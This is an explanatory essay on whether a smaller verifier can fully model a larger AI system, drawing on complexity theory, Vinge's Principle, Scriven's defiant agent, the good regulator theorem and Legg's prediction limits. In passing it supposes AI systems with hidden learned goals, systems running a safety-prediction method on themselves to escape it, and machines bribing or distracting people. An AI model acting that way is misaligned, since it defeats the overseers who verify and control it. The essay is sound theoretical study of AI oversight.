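# Can a smaller verifier fully model a larger AI system?

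## What "capacity" and "fully model" mean, and the compression argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) verification means checking whether an AI system behaves as it should. The system being checked is the target system, and whatever checks it is the verifier. A verifier can be a person who reads a chatbot's answers, a program that tests them, or a second AI model that watches the chatbot. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) also counted oracles, communities and superintelligences as verifiers, and proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects, including their minimum and maximum complexity.

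The verifier is often smaller than its target, because a copy of a large model costs as much to run as the original, and a developer who wants every answer checked will usually use something cheaper. Some researchers infer from this difference in size that the verifier can never fully model the target, and that the target will eventually do something the verifier did not predict. This inference is the compression argument. How much of it is true depends on what "capacity" and "fully model" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

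### The argument step by step

1. To model a target system fully, a verifier must be able to give the target's exact output for every input, without having seen that output.
2. A verifier can do this only if it contains all the information that determines the target's behaviour.
3. No verifier can contain more information than its capacity allows.
4. The verifier's capacity is smaller than the amount of information that determines the target's behaviour.
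5. Conclusion: the verifier cannot fully model the target. It has to rely on heuristics, approximations or samples, and some of the target's behaviour will come as a surprise.

An early version of the argument appears in Yampolskiy (2014), *The Universe of Minds*. He treats every mind as a program, which is a finite string of bits and therefore a whole number. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so however many states a human mind has, some possible minds have far more. Yampolskiy then applies the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share one) and concludes that no human could ever fully understand those larger minds. But in the same paper, he counts one mind as understanding another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Such prediction is a weaker requirement than matching the other mind state for state,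 and the pigeonhole principle does not rule it out.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to explanations. A neural network might approve or refuse mortgages after weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every number in the network is accurate, but it is a copy of the network. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Yampolskiy reduced the problem to lossless compression, which shrinks a file while keeping every bit recoverable, and no lossless method can shorten every file.

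Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a similar premise about an agent and its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his head, so once he knows which game it is, he knows what every button press will do. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about how it works. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this in a setting where the environment's dynamics simulate the agent and the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent.

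A verifier usually stands outside its target, as Alexei does, but that doesn't make it the smaller of the two. So premise 4, which holds automatically for Emmy, is a claim about two particular systems when applied to a verifier. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a verifier that mispredicts even one input in 10^30 has failed to model its target fully. The premises don't establish whether such failures are common or whether any of them matters.

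### Four kinds of capacity

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of theorems about what AI cannot do and related most of them to "capacity disparity", a mismatch in size between two things. The capacity in question changes from one group of theorems to the next. In one it is the complexity of a formal system, in another a learner's finite stock of experience, in another memory and computing power. For a verifier, four kinds are worth keeping apart:

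- Description length: how many bits it takes to write the verifier down, its program and its stored knowledge together, in the shortest way possible.
- Working memory: how much the verifier can hold at one time while it works.
- Computing time: how many steps it can take before it has to answer.
- Learned skill: which distinctions it has learned to draw, and what it has learned to do with them.

A program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of pi indefinitely, so a short description can specify a great deal of computing. Two models of equal size and speed can have very different skills if one was trained on computer code and the other on poetry.

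Skill is the hardest of the four to put on a scale. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents an evaluator by a partition of all possible inputs into cells. Two inputs share a cell if the evaluator cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same verdict. Two evaluators may each distinguish inputs that the other cannot, in which case neither ranks above the other. Premise 4 assumes that one capacity is smaller than the other, but skill in this sense may have no such ordering. Telling inputs apart is also necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that outputs an exact copy of its input distinguishes all inputs without understanding any of them.

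### Three tasks

Premise 1 equates fully modelling a system with reproducing it, which means giving its exact output for every input. Most people who want to verify an AI system want to certify it or check its outputs instead. Certifying means establishing that a stated property holds for all of a system's outputs. A lift engineer can certify that the brake will hold at any load up to the rated limit without knowing which floors the passengers will choose. Checking means deciding whether one given output is correct or acceptable. A customer can check a new key by trying it in the door, without knowing how to cut keys.

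The engineer certifies without reproducing, whereas someone with an exact copy of a target system can reproduce any of its outputs by running the copy. That person still does not know whether some input would make the system write malicious code, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of openly released language models, the smallest of which has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That allows more than 10^480 different prompts of just 100 tokens.

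### Counting bits

To say how much information determines a behaviour, one needs a measure of information in a single object. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. In symbols,

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x },

where x is the object written as zeros and ones, U is some fixed general-purpose computer, q is a program for it, and |q| is the length of that program. Take three strings of a million bits each. One alternates 0 and 1 from start to finish, and a one-line program prints it. Another records a million coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. The last consists of the first million binary digits of pi. It looks as disordered as the coin tosses, but its complexity is small, because a short program computes it.

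K depends little on the choice of computer. As Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, one universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. No program can compute K in general. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, because there may be a shorter description that no one has found.

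There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no shorter program. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses the same count to show that fewer than one in 2^d strings has a description more than d bits shorter than itself. For d = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

The same argument applies to neural networks, which compute their outputs from weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits per weight, a network with a trillion weights takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits and a verifier with a billion weights takes 1.6 × 10^10. Both sizes are realistic. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* has 1.078 billion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July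 2026. The trillion-weight network has 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, a number about 4.8 trillion digits long, while the verifier's number of settings is about 4.8 billion digits long. No scheme can give every possible target its own setting of the verifier's weights, and nearly all targets would not get one.

This count is correct, but it covers all possible targets at once, and a verifier normally faces one. It also counts sets of weights, although behaviour is what matters and different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged apart from rounding. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! such orderings, so about 43,000 bits of its description don't affect what it does. Across a hundred layers that is about 4 million bits, which is tiny compared with 1.6 × 10^13. Other redundancies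 may be much larger, and nobody knows how many distinct behaviours the possible weight settings produce.

Trained networks are not arbitrary strings, so they might be among the rare compressible ones, like the digits of pi. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a lossless method that compresses language models to roughly 70% of their original size. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) puts the information in a typical 16-bit weight at 11 to 12 bits. At that rate, the trillion-weight target still needs at least 1.1 × 10^13 bits, about 700 times the verifier's total.

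Even this saving has little to do with what the network has learned. *LCT* (2026) examines the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponents account for at least 99% of the weights in each of the largest groups, and an exponent there carries about 2.6 to 2.7 bits of information. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve carry 2.5 bits in the exponent and 10.5 in total, so by this measure trained weights are no more compressible than random numbers.

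This measure is crude because it depends only on how often each value occurs. A cleverer description might consist of the training program, the data and the random seed, from which anyone could regenerate the weights. For language models, that description is long. The smallest K2-Horizon model processed 5.03 trillion tokens in its main training phase, or about 8 × 10^13 bits before compression, which is several thousand times the size of its weights. For a program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself, the rules, learning code and seed may fit in a small file, however many weights training produces. Its description length is then small, but anyone who starts from that description must repeat the whole training run to get the behaviour.

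A complex output can still be easy to verify. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable output once outputs are complex enough, and recommends attaching a proof to each one. But the theorem behind this conclusion only rules out proofs that an output is acceptable *and* that its complexity exceeds a certain threshold, and the difficulty lies in proving the complexity. For example, if a policy forbids the digit 7 and a system prints a million random digits with no 7s, the output has no short description, but a few lines of code can check that it follows the policy.

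### The universal-machine objection

Premise 2 requires the verifier to contain the information that determines the target's behaviour. A universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program it receives, is a counterexample. The classic kind is a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Yampolskiy's 2014 paper mentions a universal Turing machine with 22 rules, in the same section as the pigeonhole argument. Its table fits in fewer than 200 bits. If its tape holds the weights of a trillion-parameter network and instructions for using them, this machine will eventually produce exactly what the network would.

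A small universal machine need not take absurdly long to imitate another machine. Neary and Woods (2011) report in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that some small machines can imitate a computation of t steps in time proportional to t², using memory proportional to what the original used. At that rate, a computation of a million steps would take something like a trillion. For many years the smallest universal machines had seemed to be exponentially slower than the machines they imitated, which the paper reports is false.

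Programmers now do a practical version of this. Willison (2026) relayed a report of Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, running on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* describes running Kimi K3, whose weights fill 1.42 TB, on a laptop with 64 GB. K3 divides most of its weights among 896 "experts" per layer and uses only 16 of them for each token. The software keeps the weights used for every token in memory and fetches experts from disk as needed, reading about 17 GB per token. It produces one token every three seconds, and took 49 seconds to name the capital of Italy in a one-sentence answer.

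This is a near copy of K3. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, the developers explain that they re-encoded the expert weights from 4 bits to 3, with a measured weight error of 19.4%. An exact copy would have to keep all 4 bits, so the laptop would have to read about a third more data per token and would need more memory for the software's cache than it can spare. The laptop's disk holds the entire model, so someone who counts the disk as part of the verifier will object that the verifier isn't smaller than the model.

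That reply shows that description length still limits a verifier that can't access the weights while it works and must store its whole model of the target internally, such as an outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial system. Under Legg's theorem, which also concerns a predictor that sees only outputs, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Once the verifier can read the weights, the only additional description it needs is a short program for running them. Working memory also becomes a less strict limit, because a verifier can use less of it by taking more time, as the laptop does.

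Computing time is harder to overcome. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, at about two arithmetic operations per weight. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need some 2,000 years to compute a single token. Faster hardware shortens this, but no verifier will process 10^480 prompts, even if it is as large as the target or larger. This kind of surprise comes from the number of possible inputs, so making the verifier as large as the target would not prevent it.

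A verifier with plenty of access and time may still lack skill. The person with 2,000 years to spare would obtain the right token but might still be unable to tell whether the finished computer program contained a security hole. Vinge's Principle, that one cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent agent will do, also depends more on ability than on storage. To meet the objection, premise 4 has to be restated as a claim that the verifier cannot read the weights, has no time to run them on the inputs that matter, or could not judge the results if it did. Only the first of these claims has much to do with compression.

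The evidence on such claims comes from several fields and bears on different tasks. Theorems about prediction, exact studies of small systems, and trials in which one model forecasts another's answers bear mainly on reproducing. Estimates of how often a system misbehaves bear on certifying. Experiments with weak judges bear on checking, as does the mathematics of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

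## Philosophical arguments that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

### Vinge's Principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once submitted a story about a human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out in detail what a much cleverer character would do, because an author who could do that would be equally clever. Alignment researchers call the general form of this idea Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from a website on alignment theory, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In steps:

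1. Suppose that Deep Blue's programmers could predict, in every position, exactly which move it would make.
2. They could then make those moves themselves in games of their own.
3. So they could play chess as well as Deep Blue.
4. They could not play as well as Deep Blue.
5. Conclusion: they could not predict its exact move in every position.

This argument is sound for people working unaided. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue's program and a computer to run it on can predict its moves, and can also play as well as Deep Blue by copying them. An unaided player can't predict the moves because they lack the program's skill and speed, not because the program is a larger system. Chess programs that run on a phone now beat every human player, although a human brain is a far larger system than a phone app.

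The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. Someone who predicts Deep Blue's moves correctly 95% of the time will get every move right in about one of eight 40-move games, and a single mistake can lose a game. So a very good predictor of Deep Blue may still be a much weaker player.

A chess player can be nearly sure who will win even when she is unsure of each move her opponent will make. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. The player assigns a probability to each legal move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, her hopes of winning fall, because she suspects the move is better than any she had considered. The same move from RandomBlue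 raises her hopes.

The two opponents differ because the observer has not worked out where each move leads. In a simplified game with ten positions, each offers three moves, only one of which preserves the win. If the observer can't tell which one it is, she gives each move a probability of one third. A player that always finds the winning move is certain to win, while a player that chooses at random wins one game in 59,049 (3^10). She assigns the same move probabilities to both players, so her confidence about the result comes entirely from knowing how each player chooses.

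Anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves must therefore approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do, but they can still reason about all its possible actions together. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew that it would make whichever move its search rated most likely to win. In the theory of agents that design their own successors, a designer may refer to the successor's actions only inside a quantifier, in statements that begin "for every action the successor takes". The designer can use such a statement to certify the successor without reproducing its behaviour, and Vinge's Principle does not rule this out.

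This kind of reasoning worked for Deep Blue because people had written down what counts as winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay connected with a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, object that nobody writes down the goals of a trained network. They imagine a robot that has become good at finding a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it will start painting the ground once it has access to red paint. Past behaviour can't show which goal it learned, because the robot would behave identically in both cases until then. So near certainty about the result requires either knowledge of how the system chooses or a long record in situations like the next one, and both are available for chess programs.

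The principle fails in simple domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know perfect play. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that this changes if the real task is to beat a human opponent, whom a machine might bribe or distract. In richer domains, people may not know all the rules and may fail to recognise a solution when they see it, like someone from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. Such a person could neither predict nor check the design because they don't know the physics, and a larger memory would not fix that.

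*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's Principle into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy limits the result to predicting specific actions precisely and consistently, and accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also quotes people who expected to predict a good deal about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out.

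Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow from his proof, which concerns exact actions, because many different actions can be safe. If a chess program chooses from a list of only legal moves, its programmers can prove that it will never make an illegal move, even if they don't know which move it will choose. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and target. But a chess grandmaster is easier to predict than a beginner when only one move avoids checkmate.

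### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a stronger conclusion than Yampolskiy's proof supports. They choose a set of acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives, and argue that no method could establish in advance that a highly intelligent system will stay within it. Their argument turns on what would happen if the system used the method on itself:

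1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction method exists for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that makes unacceptable outcomes more or less likely.
3. Conclusion: no such method exists.

They derive premise 2 from three further claims: a safety-prediction method can predict the deliberations that bear on safety, a sufficiently intelligent system can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself, and a safety-prediction method has to be simpler than the system it applies to. The third claim resembles the compression argument's premise that the verifier has less capacity than its target. In that argument a small verifier is a problem because it lacks information, whereas here it is a problem because the target can run it.

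The paper offers no proof of premise 1 and relies on its intuitive appeal. People weigh reasons to find out what to do, and any earlier guess about the outcome may have missed something. The paper accepts that an outsider with detailed knowledge of someone's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. It adds that the calculation would take far more computing than the choice itself, so it would not help the person decide.

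One weak point is the step from predicting safety to predicting deliberation. If the chess program could read the proof that it makes only legal moves, it would learn that it will obey the rules, which it does not deliberate about, but it would still have to search for a good move. The conflict with premise 1 arises only for a system that weighs whether to cause harm and could decide either way. A developer might hope to certify a system precisely because it has no such decision to make.

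Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not apply to probabilistic prediction. To extend it, they would have to claim that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions even with high probability. They find this implausible, since a person can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they will not have ice cream for dinner. The argument is therefore compatible with a method that puts the chance of a harmful action at one in a million. They would accept such a method only if it had a provable margin of error, and they know of no such method for systems likely to have general intelligence. This separate objection depends on the state of statistics and computer science rather than on the nature of deliberation.

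The paper also discusses a predictor that is more complex than its target but less intelligent. The target might be unable to run it, in which case premise 2 would no longer hold. If the predictor were generally intelligent, predicting it would require another system, and so on without end. A "stupid but complex" predictor would avoid this regress, but the paper treats the idea as purely stipulative.

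Chess endgame tablebases give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Consulting them takes no reasoning, yet anyone can use them to find any mistake that even the strongest player makes in those positions. They fill many terabytes, far more than a chess program, but a fairly short program can regenerate them. Nobody knows how to build an equivalent for a system that holds open-ended conversations, because nobody can list the situations it could face.

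Another solution is to prevent the system from using the method, for example by keeping its own code from it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc and doubt that anyone could build a flexible learner that can't learn one relatively simple thing. But denying the system access to the method or to its own weights is enough for as long as the security holds, even if the system could understand the method.

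### The agent who defies prediction

In the self-prediction argument, the target has no wish to be unpredictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered someone who does. His agent must choose one of several options and wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. In symbols, let ū_i be the value to the agent of option i if the predictor has foreseen it, and let u be the value of causing a surprise. Scriven calls the agent contrapredictive if

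u > max ū_i − min ū_i,

so that even the worst option, taken unexpectedly, is worth more than the best option taken as predicted. The proof is brief:

1. The agent knows all the information about her that the predictor is using.
2. She has time to work out what that information implies about her choice before she has to choose.
3. Suppose that it implies, correctly, that she will choose option A.
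4. She works this out and chooses something else.
5. This contradicts step 3, so the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

An agent with n options could choose at random, which would cut the predictor's chance of success to 1/n. Scriven's claim is stronger because it does not depend on chance and applies however much the predictor learns. He noted that the same motive is easy to program into a computer. He also accepted that vague predictions remain possible. If there are a hundred options, anyone can say with confidence that the agent will not choose the hundredth. Less specific predictions can be made with more confidence, and the theorem rules out only high confidence in a highly specific one.

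Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a reply published in 1966, found a hidden premise about computing time. The predictor's failure matters only if the predictor had enough time to finish its calculation, and the agent can defy the prediction only if she had enough time to repeat that calculation. How much time each one needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Let p be the number of steps available to the predictor and c the number available to the agent. The predictor needs at least f(c) steps to follow the agent's reasoning, and the agent needs at least g(p) steps to duplicate the predictor's. Scriven's story therefore requires

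p ≥ f(c) and c ≥ g(p).

For instance, if following a calculation always takes more steps than the calculation itself, then p must be larger than c and c must be larger than p, so the scenario is impossible. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it. Without it, the result depends on which of them runs out of time. The prediction stands if the predictor finishes and the agent does not, but a predictor that cannot finish has to guess.

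"Scriven on Human Unpredictability" grants that for any predictor there is some agent it cannot predict. Scriven wanted to show something much stronger, that there is one agent whom no predictor can predict. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as having a larger number for every whole number doesn't mean that one whole number is larger than all the others. Giving the agent unlimited time doesn't save Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. Both would then calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

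This exchange implies that a verifier must have enough computing time to out-calculate a defiant target, or it can only guess what the target will do. But this assumes that the target knows what the verifier knows. Scriven himself observed that a predictor with secret information about the agent may succeed, and should save that information until the gain is large, because acting on it may reveal it.

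Later philosophers removed the race by making the predictor announce its prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". However much information, time and computing power the predictor has, its prediction will still be wrong, because the box receives it before acting. This is a version of the diagonal construction, in which a system receives a prediction of its behavior and then does the opposite. Mathematicians use this construction to prove limits on what programs can decide.

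The box is also simple enough to describe completely in one sentence, and an onlooker who sees which prediction goes in knows which light will flash. As Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, a predictor may work out and store the right answer but be unable to reveal it without making it false. An encyclopedia article, *Self Prediction*, suggests that the predictor make its forecast from a dungeon or a distant planet, where it cannot tell the agent.

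Philosophers still disagree about the source of the paradox. Victor Gijsbers traced every version to undecidability, which means that no procedure can settle certain questions. Rummens replied that some versions contain no undecidable question. Ismael concludes that nothing inside the universe could have a complete basis for prediction, because no set of local facts can guarantee that nothing else will interfere. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox affects whether deterministic systems are predictable. The predictor's size is not the obstacle in any of these positions. A very small predictor can predict the red and green box if it does not announce its answer, but a predictor of any size fails if it has to.

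### Does an overseer have to match its target?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction, then turn to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. They cite the good regulator theorem as evidence that anything controlling an AI system must share its structure. They argue that such an overseer would be about as complex as the AI, or more so, and would need just as much oversight.

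An earlier result in cybernetics, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, seems to point the same way. Variety here means the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose that a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can arise from at most R of the disturbances, one for each response. The number of outcomes, Z, must therefore satisfy

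Z ≥ D / R.

If a regulator has 3 responses to 12 disturbances, at least 4 different outcomes will occur. It needs 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

The law holds only if no single response can deal with several disturbances. A fuse doesn't meet this condition, because it responds in the same way to thousands of different faults that can send too much current through a circuit. An off switch is similar, since switching a system off has much the same effect whatever the system was about to do. An overseer may therefore need only two responses, "continue" and "stop", although it still has to know when to use each.

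The good regulator theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A system produces an event s, the regulator produces a response r, and together they fix an outcome z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so its response is a function of the event, r = h(s).

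To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers event s with r1 and sometimes with r2, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses it uses for s must therefore lead to the same outcome. Always using just one of them gives the same result and is the simplest policy.

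*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely events. The regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses to one of them, so one outcome has probability 5/6 and another 1/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. Always choosing the better response reduces the entropy to zero.

This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. *A Straightforward Explanation* adds that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by giving the same response whatever the system does. Because low entropy is the only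 standard of success, a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F counts as a good regulator.

It is also unclear how far the theorem covers ordinary feedback. In a discussion of that explanation, one commenter points out that a household thermostat measures the outcome, room temperature, and never observes the disturbances that change it. Another replies that the theorem can still apply if one splits the process into short time steps. Either way, the thermostat needs no model of the weather, the walls or the people in the room.

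The theorem therefore does not support the claim that an overseer must be as complex as its target. A function can send many events to one response, so the simplest optimal regulator never needs more responses than the system has events, and it may need far fewer. The 1970 paper does use the word "isomorphic", which normally implies a one-to-one match, but its proof establishes only the function h. The theorem also does not show that small overseers are good enough, because it does not cover how hard h is to compute. An overseer that must block every program with a security hole and allow all others has only two responses, but choosing correctly between them could take enormous skill or computing time.

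Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator does need a real model. The regulator first receives information about the system and decides what to remember, then learns which of many problems it must solve. If it must solve every problem optimally while storing as little as possible, and the range of problems is wide enough, its memory must contain the probabilities of all the system's possible states given the early information. An overseer that has to be ready for any question about its target is in this position, but one that will face only a single question, such as whether a bank transfer exceeds a limit, can forget nearly everything else.

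*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator, even one that senses only part of its surroundings, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensor data. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem therefore applies even to simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent internal model, and successful control does not require the controller's model to have any minimum complexity.

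Virgo and colleagues' definition of regulation also shows how someone could certify a system without predicting its path. They look for a set of joint states of the regulator and its environment in which every state is acceptable and leads, one step later, to a state in the set. If the system starts inside such a set, it will stay acceptable forever, whichever route it takes. They note that proving a particular set has this property may be much easier than finding the largest set that does. The proof has to cover one step from every state in the set. A little algebra is enough for a thermostat, but a language model has too many possible prompts for that, so any proof would have to rely on the structure of the network.

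## Mathematical proofs of what a limited verifier cannot do

The box that flashes red when told "green" defeats a predictor only because the predictor has to announce its answer. A program that contains a copy of the predictor doesn't need the announcement. It runs the copy, reads the prediction and does the opposite. In 2006, Legg used this construction to prove that a program able to predict every target up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. This result comes close to proving the compression argument.

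### What a short program can predict

In Legg's setting, the target is a program that writes an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and the predictor is a program that reads the first n bits and names the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It has learned the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. In symbols, p learns x₁x₂x₃… if there is a number m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

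Nobody needs to know m, so an observer may never be sure that the predictor has made its last mistake. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity.

Any sequence that a program can write has an error-free predictor about as short as that program. The predictor counts the bits it has read, runs the program until it has written one more bit than that, and outputs the last bit.

Some predictors are far shorter than their targets. For example, a program that writes a billion coin tosses followed by zeros forever will almost certainly be about a billion bits long, because it has to contain the tosses. A predictor that always outputs 0 fits in one line of code. It gets about half of the first billion bits wrong and every later bit right. Legg's Lemma 3.2 shows that this one predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity.

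The zeros are not essential. A short program can learn any sequence that repeats a block forever, even a block of a billion random bits, by looking for the shortest block that fits everything so far. It gets the information it needs from the target's output. Legg's measure counts only the predictor's own program, not the billion bits it has to look back at, so a verifier like this has a short description but needs a large working memory. Learning a sequence is also weaker than reproducing it, because the verifier can make half a billion mistakes early on, and one of them may matter.

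### Building a sequence that defeats a given predictor

Legg's Lemma 3.3 uses a diagonal construction to show that, for any predictor, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, and that this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it.

Suppose that the predictor names whichever bit has been more common so far, and says 0 if there is a tie.

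| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The result is 10101…, a simple alternating sequence. A second predictor, which starts with 0 and then always predicts the opposite of the last bit, is right every time after its first guess. But the same construction applied to the second predictor gives 11111…, which the second predictor always gets wrong and the first learns easily.

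The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Given any such list, Cantor built a new sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence therefore differs from every sequence on the list.

The program that writes the bad sequence consists of the predictor p and a short loop that flips p's answers. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is the length of the loop, which is the same for every predictor.

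The same limit applies to a predictor that tosses coins. The target can simulate the predictor, estimate how likely it is to output 0 or 1, and output the less likely bit. The predictor will then do no better than random guessing.

### Predicting every target up to a given size

Suppose now that someone wants one program that learns every sequence of complexity n or less. Legg's Theorem 4.3 gives a lower limit on its size:

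1. There is a sequence ω on which the program p is always wrong.
2. Since p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, ω must have complexity greater than n.
3. The complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c.
4. Conclusion: K(p) is greater than n − c.

This limit is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly more complex than n that eventually predicts all of these sequences correctly. It stores a single number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits write forever. After reading k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose output matches the k bits it has read and predicts that program's next bit. Early on, the h programs may include some that later stop writing, but eventually only those that write forever remain. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits.

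The compression argument is therefore correct about description length for a verifier that must handle every target up to a given size. A verifier slightly larger than the largest target is also enough if it has unlimited time.

Theorem 4.3 applies when someone chooses the predictor first and an opponent then picks the target, so the predictor would have to work for every target the opponent could pick. People who verify an AI system usually have a particular system to check and can design the verifier to suit it. The theorem does not rule out a three-line program that predicts one particular trillion-weight network, just as one line is enough for the sequence of a billion coin tosses followed by zeros.

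A single sequence can also defeat all short predictors at once. Scriven had tried to show that one agent can defeat every predictor, and Legg gets a similar result by limiting the predictors' length. He combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one, which always follows whichever of them has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then builds the sequence on which this combination is always wrong. The predictor being followed makes a mistake at every step, so all of them make infinitely many and none ever learns the sequence, which has a complexity of about n.

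### Why more computing time does not help

The predictors in these theorems already have unlimited time. Extra time does not help against the diagonal construction because the target runs a copy of the predictor for as long as the predictor takes. Legg notes that the same proof works if complexity includes time or memory, as long as flipping a bit takes little of either. A verifier that takes an hour for each prediction will therefore fail on some target that takes only slightly more than an hour for each bit.

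The result changes if the target has a time limit and the predictor does not. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes one short program that learns every sequence whose nth bit, for all n beyond some point, appears within 2^n steps. After reading n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first one whose output matches the bits it has read, and predicts that program's next bit. Any AI system that people can run is well within the time limit, which by the 300th bit allows about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

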